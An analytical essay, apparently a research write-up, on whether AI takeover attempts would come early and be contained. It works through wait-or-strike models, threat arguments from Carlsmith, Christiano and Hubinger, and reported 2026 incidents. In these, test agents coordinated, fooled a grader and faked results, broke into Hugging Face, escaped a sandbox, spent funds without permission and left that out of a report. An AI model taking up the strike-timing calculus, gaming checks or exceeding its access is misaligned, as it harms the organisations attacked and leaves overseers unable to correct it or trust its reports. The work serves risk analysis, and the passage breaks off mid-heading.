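To make nearly every attempt succeed, the system would have to keep waiting until it was almost certain to win, and that isn't always in its interest. Suppose its chance of success is 5% in the first quarter of some year, then 20%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 74% in the quarters after that, and never gets any higher. The best time to strike depends on how likely the system is to last through each quarter:

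| Chance of lasting each quarter | Best quarter to strike | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Fifth | 70% |
| 50% | Third | 45% |
| 20% | First | 5% |

Even the most secure of these systems doesn't wait for its chance of success to rise from 70% to 74%, because the gain is too small to justify a 10% risk of losing everything. In general, a system with a 90% chance of lasting another quarter should wait only if its chance of success will grow by more than a ninth of its present value. Such a system never gains by waiting once its chance of success is above 90%, because an increase of a ninth would take it past 100%.

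In a footnote to his 2021 argument, Carlsmith suggests that the period in which AI systems seek power but can't yet tell when people will catch them could be very short, or might not happen at all. The strategic awareness that lets a system see the benefits of power may be closely related to the kind that lets it see the downsides of getting caught, and avoid it. A system that develops one may soon develop the other, even if AI progress in general is gradual.

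Carlsmith says this could be true in principle. If it is, a period with few incidents would be hard to interpret. Misbehaviour would become rarer as systems got better at predicting what people would notice, and developers might conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence. For example, a system trained not to lie might have learned only to avoid the lies that people detect.

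But a system can know that getting caught is bad for it without knowing how likely it is to get caught. To apply the model, an AI system would have to estimate its chance of winning a conflict that has never happened, against defences that people may have hidden from it. It would also have to predict how that chance will change and when its developers will replace it. A system that believes it has a 60% chance when the true figure is 10% will usually fail even if it follows the rule correctly.

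Errors like this matter more when there are many systems. If a hundred misaligned systems are waiting, and each has an independent 2% chance of badly overrating itself and striking too early, there is an 87% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The first attempt would probably come from the most overconfident system rather than a typical one. The argument that systems would wait therefore assumes that nearly all of them judge their chances well. But near-copies of a single model may all make the same estimate, in which case people are hardly more likely to see an early mistake from a hundred systems than from one.

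The model also leaves out the system's goals. A system whose only goal is to finish a task due on Friday gains nothing from a takeover next year, so its *p₂* can be treated as zero.

### One shock and many systems

Shared judgements become more dangerous if one event can change them in all the systems at once. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how this could happen in a world that has handed much of its work to AI. He starts with training, where developers search for systems that perform well. A system that wants influence for itself has a good reason to perform well, because that is how it gets more influence. If developers reward systems for seeming trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best strategy for such a system too.

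At first, these influence-seeking systems make money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. Society's defences against them, which Christiano calls "immune systems", work only while they understand more than the systems they are meant to catch. Once AI outthinks people, the defences have to be largely automated, and some of them may then be influence-seekers as well.

Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano thinks that until then, an influence-seeking system does best by playing along with human institutions, because they will still be there to reward or punish it. After that point, he thinks it has more to gain from holding influence when the institutions collapse.

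He expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response and make the disturbance larger. This pushes other systems into conditions unlike their training, and more of them fail. Frightened people also make mistakes. From the outside, this might look much like the breakdown of any complicated machine. But when it is over, powerful influence-seeking systems are still running, and people can't get rid of them.

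The inequality from the waiting model shows how the short-term correlation advantage that Carlsmith describes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* could arise. Before the crisis, each system sees a 5% chance of gaining lasting influence if it acts now and a 54% chance if it waits. Then a cyberattack cripples several governments, and a few AI systems start taking over data centres. Another system might now see a 50% chance if it joins in. It might also expect people to inspect every AI system after the crisis, which cuts its chance of surviving while it waits from 90% to 40%. Waiting now gives it only a 24% chance of lasting influence (0.4 × 0.6), and thousands of systems could make the same calculation in the same afternoon.

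The system that starts such a cascade could be weak, one of the overconfident systems that people would normally defeat easily. This is the main point Christiano's scenario adds to the case for a decisive first incident, because the first system's weakness isn't reassuring if enough others are ready to follow.

It matters a great deal how many AI systems would be misaligned. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that advanced AI systems will probably be very alike. He expects training a frontier system to cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing system. The few that trained their own would imitate whatever had already worked. He concludes that either nearly all advanced systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. If they are misaligned and deceptive, they could easily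 coordinate and would all wait for the best moment, so one would be unlikely to act alone first and give people a warning.

A critic commenting on Hubinger's post argued that systems with the same basic design may still receive different further training for different jobs, which could change their goals. He also noted that humans are very similar yet constantly fail to cooperate. Even exact copies might each seek power for themselves. Hubinger replied that further training probably does little more than specify which task a general system should do. If the critic is right about this training, a crisis would lead some systems to seek power while others stayed on the human side, perhaps enough to keep the power grid running.

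Similar systems are more dangerous once a crisis has begun, but they may be easier to understand beforehand. If ten thousand instances of one model share a dangerous disposition, investigators who catch one early can learn something about the rest. Hubinger's critic thought that someone might well demonstrate the problem convincingly before any takeover attempt, and that similarity between systems does little to prevent this.

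Christiano expects AI systems to cause some serious failures before any decisive one. For example, an automated company might run off with its investors' money, or an automated police system might start seizing resources and resist shutdown. But he worries that people may be reluctant to pay for expensive precautions without a clear warning shot, and that if they are good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones. People would then face the first really large failure having dealt with hundreds of petty incidents but nothing close to it.

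Christiano's argument requires a fairly particular order of events. Automation spreads gradually, so there should be a period when a correlated failure could cost trillions of dollars but people could still recover, because enough of them would remember how to run ports and power stations by hand. Wars and cyberattacks will presumably happen in that period too. For the first trillion-dollar incident to be decisive, nearly all the influence-seeking systems would have to recognise that it was too early to act and stay quiet through each of these crises. The argument therefore depends on the same good judgement as the argument from waiting, but in thousands of systems and under conditions that none of them has met in training.

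## Why might AI systems act early, fail and be contained?

The case for a decisive first incident relies on AI systems being able to wait until they are ready and to tell when that is. A system whose developer is about to replace it may not be able to wait. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of seizing power today and would have a 60% chance next year. If it has a 90% chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, chance of taking over. But if its developer plans to switch it off on Monday and it expects only a 5% chance of avoiding this, waiting gives it a 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, chance. Acting today gives it a 5% chance, so it acts, even though it will probably fail.

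A system can face the same pressure if it expects retraining to change its goals. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that people would get no meaningful warning before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists changes to models' weights among the reasons this assumption now looks weaker. The pressure disappears, though, if the system expects its successor to share its goals. A developer that reuses the training method that produced a faulty goal may produce the same goal again. The old system could then leave the takeover to the new one.

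Rivals also shorten the time a system has to act. Suppose a misaligned system has five misaligned rivals with different goals. Each month, each rival has a 2% chance of making an attempt that ruins the system's prospects, either by succeeding or by failing and leading people to tighten security everywhere. The chance that no rival does so for a year is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. If waiting a year would otherwise give the system a 60% chance of success, its overall chance is only 18%, so it should act now if its current chance is higher. With twenty rivals, the overall chance from waiting falls to about half a percent. Each rival can make the same calculation, which gives all of them a reason to act even earlier.

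Some systems may also act early because their goals have short deadlines. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2020 question about warning shots imagined a superintelligent system that wants only to have its own computer case damaged within the next hour. It has no time to invent anything exotic, so it hacks a nuclear missile and aims it at itself. The damage would be terrible, but the strike would also destroy the system and end the incident. Another reader suggested a system that doesn't understand that it runs on a physical machine. It might make no backups, or destroy the data centre it is running in. That reader put the chance of a warning shot from self-defeating systems like this at between 2% and 10%. This lack of understanding seems less likely now than in 2020, since current language models can explain that they run in data centres.

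### Crimes with limited aims

The reader who predicted that AI employees would embezzle money and AI soldiers would desert also expected AI assistants to threaten and manipulate their users, and expected these systems to often try to cover up what they had done. The reader thought such failures would be rare compared with the amount of work AI systems did, but would cause occasional scandals, and that plenty of people would work on the problem because nobody wants AI employees that steal. People would see nothing frightening except failed takeovers only if practically every misaligned system wanted control of the world and would settle for nothing less. The reader gave this a probability of perhaps 10% to 20%.

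Kokotajlo's best candidate for a frightening failure was a scenario in which an AI system with little to gain from waiting tries to escape and conquer the world, even though it knows it has only a 1% chance of success. It gets part of the way and fails. He put the probability of something like this at about 5%.

In a later discussion, another forum participant estimated the probability of different kinds of incident, assuming that capability grows without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can do the harm in question. They gave 90% to crimes such as embezzlement, 60% to major harm such as an AI system secretly blowing up an enemy's building, and 20% to a failed takeover.

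These figures are all guesses, and none concerns a trillion dollars of damage. Still, they suggest that the first serious misbehaviour is more likely to be a crime with a limited aim than a failed conquest. An AI employee that steals $5 million is far below the trillion-dollar threshold. A crime with a limited aim can usually reach it only if the damage is far larger than the gain, as with the storage agent that destroyed thousands of customers' backups to avoid being replaced.

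### What a failed attempt costs

The wait-or-strike calculation leaves out the option of continuing to do the job. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith describes what a system would have to weigh before going rogue, or seeking power in ways people did not intend. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under another name.

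Whether she does it depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. Call the values of these things *S*, *A*, *I* and *F*, and let *p* be her chance of success. Then she steals only if

*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Suppose the money is worth 10 to her, having to lie and steal reduces that to 9, a failed theft is worth 0 and her job is worth 6. With an even chance of success, stealing is worth 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, which is less than her job, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 67%. If she learns that the company is about to fire her, the job may be worth only 2, and then any chance above about 22% is enough.

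An AI system facing replacement is in a similar position, because it has less to lose from failing and less to gain from waiting. Developers can influence each part of the calculation by making success less likely, training stronger inhibitions or making the honest option more attractive. Carlsmith expects a mixture of these methods to matter, much as societies prevent crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong.

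But the consequences of failure also give weak systems a reason not to attempt a takeover at all. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) discusses a well-known imaginary AI that has to make one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over the world has no downside. If the system is already 99.5% sure that the paperclip exists, and a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of getting it destroyed, the attempt makes the system worse off. A system with modest goals may therefore turn down a takeover even with a 99% chance of success.

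Smaller grabs for power are more likely to be worth the risk than a takeover attempt. The 2024 essay points out that AI systems might seek only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. A system can often get these long before it could take over, and people may punish it less severely if it fails. So the consequences of failure probably make early incidents less ambitious rather than preventing them.

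One reader commenting under that essay thought that even very capable systems would often prefer to stay within the law, because wars are expensive and other AI systems would fight back if a takeover threatened their goals. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could sell its labour and buy a gigantic number of them. A less hopeful reader thought that a misaligned system would see almost no value in any arrangement that people would accept, and would choose plans that looked harmless while slowly improving its position. Another pointed out that a system could take power peacefully, for instance by inventing an ideology that persuades people to serve it.

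Carlsmith says that arguments about AI risk, including his own from 2021, have often skipped these trade-offs. He thinks they matter much less for a system that could take over easily and in many different ways. Such a system can ignore the consequences of failure because it will hardly ever fail. If it has an inhibition about lying, it can probably take over without lying. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative is then enough. The systems that are most likely to fail therefore have the most reason to hold back.

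### How much power would they want?

Thorstad doubts that this slight preference would exist. As his bank-robbery example suggests, an agent can find power useful and still have scruples about seizing it. Fear of failure helps stop people from trying to rule the world, but most people also find the idea unappealing. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments that AI systems would be different fail.

Some researchers expect training to produce AI systems without moral scruples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds. He adds that the known cases in which training produced the wrong goal often involve very simple systems. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect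 keys and ignore the chests.

The refusal is decent evidence that a capable system would not misunderstand an instruction in the way Russell describes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would act. A model that gives the right answer in conversation may do something else when it has a deadline, tools and no one watching.

Others have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified version of the proof, an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being shut down. The states are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the agent, and there are 24 ways to assign those values. Shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them, so an agent with a goal chosen at random from these avoids shutdown three times out of four.

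Thorstad objects that an agent that wants to stay switched on does not necessarily want to disempower anyone. Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to make deals with.

He also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. With 97 such states and three others, the best state would be in Dreamland in 97% of the shuffles. But nobody believes that telling AI systems about Dreamland would make them safe, so counting states must be a poor way to predict what a sophisticated agent will do.

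Thorstad's last objection is that nobody picks an AI system's goals by shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and being able to swap these two values on paper doesn't mean that he nearly became a robber. A system with a reasonable capacity to learn values, and reasonable training, doesn't need luck to end up with decent ones.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. His 2024 essay repeats a comparison he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. The risk depends on whether developers can select for the right motives, which Carlsmith calls an open empirical question. Thorstad's objections seem strong against the argument that AIs will attempt takeover simply because power is useful, but weaker against arguments based on specific evidence that training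 goes wrong.

If Thorstad is right, fewer AI systems will attempt a takeover. This makes a decisive first incident less likely, and it may also mean that no incident ever causes a trillion dollars in damage.

### The most foolish system attacks first

A system that wants to take over still has to judge when it is ready, and if there are many such systems, the most overconfident will probably act first. One blogger has argued that its attempt would also expose cleverer systems that were still preparing. High intelligence does not rule out bad judgement. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy and biblical numerology, and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, believed in ghosts. The blogger also imagines engineers copying the mind of a bricklayer who gambles, drinks and thinks the Earth is flat. The copy could be worth a fortune in the building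 trade, but it could also try to conquer the world and would fail early in the attempt.

The blogger then supposes that a thousand AI systems are secretly planning to take over. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, but has to estimate this for itself. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The average time of the first attack then depends on how many systems are planning one:

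| Number of systems | Average time of first attack |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

With a thousand systems, the first attack comes about six and a half years too early, even though most of the systems would have waited roughly the right time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the systems err independently. If half of the variance in their estimates comes from something they share, such as training data, the average wait before the first attack rises to 5.4 years. If they all make the same estimate, the average wait is ten years.

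The order in which systems appear also matters. Early systems will probably be worse planners, and they have a head start. But if they believe that a takeover needs decades of preparation, better systems may arrive and finish preparing first. In one of the blogger's simulations, AI systems appeared over fifty years, the preparation they needed fell from 100 years to one, and a late, accurate system struck first. When the blogger cut the initial preparation time to 70 years, a foolish early system struck first again.

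Critics can raise several other objections. If a system improved itself from harmless to unstoppable within days, foolish earlier systems would have no time to act first, unless they had done so before it began improving. Systems might also wait until they were nearly certain of success, but every one of them would have to be that cautious to prevent an early attempt. Cautious systems might agree to restrain reckless ones. The blogger doubts that such agreements would hold, because no system could be sure that its partners were rational, and one that revealed the plot to humans might benefit.

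The first attack also need not be the first *large* incident. A system that overestimates its abilities by six years may also be bad at attacking, and it might be caught after stealing a few thousand dollars. People could then conclude that rogue AI is only a nuisance. The blogger thinks a second and third attack, each stronger than the last, would change their minds. That seems likely if the attacks are spaced out, but it wouldn't help if the failed attack prompts dozens of better-prepared systems to strike before people search for them. People catch all of the several dozen systems that do this in the blogger's story, but they are no longer able to in Christiano's story of cascading failures.

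### Defenders have AI too

An AI system that attacks early also has to beat opponents who use AI themselves. By the time developers can build a system that could have overwhelmed the world of 2020, governments, banks and security firms will have been using slightly weaker systems for some time, and perhaps equally good ones. The attack's success therefore depends on how far ahead of the defenders the system is.

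A rogue AI system's ability to support itself also depends on how capable its competitors are. Someone with sole access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could probably have made a fortune in 2011, but a business that relied on it today would quickly lose to competitors with much better models. A rogue system would have to pay for or steal computing power while competing with companies and governments that can run larger models on better hardware. This argument is weaker if capable models become very cheap to run. A rogue system could also reduce its need for computing power by writing ordinary malicious software to do much of its work.

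Carlsmith uses a version of the argument against the assumption that the first superintelligent system could take over alone. The developer's earlier models could already have spent a long time improving its computer security and testing its monitoring, and they might help watch the new system. Other developers' systems would be improving too. Carlsmith is unsure how much advantage superintelligence would give against many fast systems that are only somewhat better than humans. But his best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily break through the best defences of early 2025.

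Some defenders are better protected than others. A leading developer may be able to use its newest model to hunt for an escaped copy, while a small water company relies on ten-year-old software, and an attacker can choose to target the water company. Better AI for defenders may therefore do more to stop a takeover than to prevent expensive damage, which is roughly what a large but contained incident requires.

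The defence also relies on AI systems that might themselves be misaligned and could join the system they are supposed to restrain, as in Carlsmith's example of agents B, C and D. Tools without long-term goals would be safer, and a program doesn't need such goals to search code for backdoors. The forum participant who put the probability of a failed takeover at 20% excluded cases where only other AI systems stop the attempt, reasoning that humans would have lost meaningful control by then.

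### If only the patient ones are left

The reader who expected theft and desertion also saw how such incidents could give people false confidence. Companies have strong reasons to get rid of AI systems that steal, threaten customers or disobey orders, and they will probably get better at it. The reader thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate all the other failures until only those of patient, treacherous AI systems were left.

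Suppose developers produce 100 misaligned systems over several years. Ninety misbehave whenever they see an opportunity, and ten wait. Testing catches 95% of the impulsive systems but only 5% of the patient ones. After one round of testing, four or five impulsive systems and nine or ten patient ones remain. After a second, there are still about nine patient systems and probably no impulsive ones. Visible misbehaviour has almost disappeared, and about 98% of the remaining misaligned systems are patient.

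A ship's captain might make the same mistake. Sailors who plan a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain may never see a failed attempt. He is much more likely to see theft and drunkenness. If he punishes these until they stop, he may think his crew is loyal, even though the mutineers were never among the sailors he punished.

This reply is weaker if training against visible misbehaviour also changes the motives behind it. A system trained not to steal from customers might come to care about them, as Thorstad would expect of a capable learner, or it might learn only to avoid stealing when they are likely to check their accounts. Both would look the same in the tests it has passed. Patient systems also still face replacement and rivals, which can set a deadline that makes even a careful system gamble. Some could therefore act early and fail even if only patient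 systems remain.

By then, however, a failed attempt would come from a system that had passed every test and could probably do far more damage than the systems caught stealing earlier. Those early failures could protect developers from later attempts if, after catching a system stealing, they look for others that have the same goals but have not yet acted. If they only train that system to stop stealing, they may have very little warning of the next attempt.

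## What do the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

Until July 2026, arguments about whether AI systems would act early and get caught relied mostly on hypothetical cases. That month, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI took another week to realise that the attackers were its own models.

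OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review, was published the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

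### A test with impossible tasks

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software with a known flaw and has to break in through that flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

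Some of the tasks seem to have no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). It also found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task and days of computing time left had a strong reason to look for another way to pass.

On 8 July, one such agent found that it could leave messages in a service that all the agents used to install software, and it asked for help. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

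The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They spent the next few days trying to fool this grader. OpenAI did not use one, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

They organised this work much as people might. One agent acted as a manager and sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others set up mailboxes, claimed ownership of shared files and gave each other the right to veto risky steps. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. One hesitated because it still had a large budget, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

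The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking there for records that would show how the grader worked. After one of them found a way in on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code.

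Many agents recognised that this was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them from taking part. One agent refused. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using the stolen credentials.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators think some outside process ended these runs unexpectedly, but they don't know why. The attack had therefore lost most of its strength before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so the lockout is poor evidence of how easily people could have stopped the attack at its height.

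### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes in the shared software service. |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team observes agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
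| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings the service down. Staff find that someone has gained administrator access to it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems. |
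| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face caught the attack by itself and had reported it to law enforcement before disclosing it publicly, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July what the message board meant. They had repaired the broken service, but within days agents found a new way to use it for messages.

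This fits METR's earlier finding that agents in February and March could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation. Once OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July, it took about a day to discover the connection between its agents and Hugging Face. But by then the new board had been in use for eleven days, and agents' inability to hide from an active investigation is less reassuring if nobody starts one.

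A separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert that began the search. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

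### More incidents come to light

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The earliest of these tests took place in April. In tests with safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents, not only OpenAI's research model, have improvised message boards.

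METR had already collected smaller cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes most of these incidents happened during real use rather than in tests. Anthropic had reported 21 of the 24, and OpenAI had reported three.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, one that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by agents there. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

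Under the new rules, OpenAI reported six further incidents in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It reported another four in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Around the same time, a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Ofonagoro (2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*) takes this as a sign of gaps in oversight. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*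 (2026).

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that after a reset of its working context, an agent had written, but never run, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. If so, training intended to make the agent safer also led it to misbehave in a new way.

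Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI. The state says the company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

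These disclosures do not reliably show how fast misbehaviour grew. After July, OpenAI searched millions of old training and test runs for similar behaviour and began publishing incidents it might previously have kept private. Both would lengthen the list even if the agents had not changed. Better evidence of a trend comes from a single training run, in which OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more often as training went on.

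Training had sometimes rewarded this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely.

### The July incident on the five tests

| Test | What happened in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Shared motive | Nearly all the agents wanted to pass ExploitGym, most ran on the same model, and training had rewarded that model for similar shortcuts. |
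| Coordination | Extensive. Agents divided up the work, shared tools and stolen credentials, and sometimes gave up their own chances to help others. |
| Growing gains | Access to one system led to credentials for the next for several days. The agents had still not fooled the grader by 13 July. |
| Surviving copies | The main coordinators stopped running on 12 July, but the keys they and others left behind let a different model regain access a week later. |
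| Remaining human control | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI could shut down the models once it knew what they had done. |

The incident was not isolated in the strict sense, because its gains did not end with the agents that made them and its causes lay partly in how OpenAI had trained the model. It was even more clearly not decisive, since people ended it within days and then investigated it at leisure.

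The incident was neither isolated nor the start of a takeover. The agents coordinated, gathered credentials and entered one system after another, as a takeover attempt would require. But whether such actions begin a takeover depends on the agents' goal, and these agents were only trying to pass a test.

The attack's cost was also far below the trillion-dollar threshold. California says that the attack occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. Even if the full cost had reached $100 million, that would be one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

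### A loss of control, or a badly limited task?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He says such events have so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets.

A United Nations scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents in July but could still stop them.

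Other people who studied the attack considered it less sinister. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). On this view, the agents were software that could do damage by pursuing a fixed objective without proper limits on how to reach it, but that had no ambition to rule.

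Evidence about the agents' motives mostly supports this. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it;
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts;
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally;
- 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour;
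- 21 wanted to help other agents.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the grader mattered more. Learning how a check works in order to defeat it is more worrying than the ordinary cheating of looking up answers, because people may one day rely on similar checks to supervise AI systems. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain results that agents faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious trials. Where the agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they were trying to trick the automated grader rather than a person.

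Better limits seem to help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use, and their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by up to a factor of 100. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but the result suggests that the July agents behaved much worse than the same models would in ordinary use.

But the agents knew about at least some limits. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Many also wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Stating a limit more clearly may not be enough to stop an agent that understands the limit and goes past it anyway.

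The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials are a small example of instrumental convergence, because even with very narrow goals they treated more access as useful. The incident also fits Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant them to have, in pursuit of a passing score rather than the task OpenAI had set. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of this in AI systems. There is now at least one, but the agents sought only a few days' access, for a trivial purpose.

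The incident can accurately be called both a loss of control and a task with poorly set limits. The agents' modest aim made the attack less dangerous than it might have been, but it didn't help OpenAI notice or stop them.

All these findings on motive call for some caution. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. Its analysis tended to reflect the agents' point of view. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They also had no mandate to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

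### Pauses and inspections

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

Another escape followed on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. During a training run, an agent left its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the agent still depended on human reviewers.

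Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. California claims that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and that it is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

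OpenAI also agreed in November to let outside evaluators work with its internal models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This addresses the danger of a system that waits before acting better than another inquiry into agents that have already been caught would. Whether such measures are enough depends on how much time a contained incident leaves for correction.

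### Agents with no reason to wait

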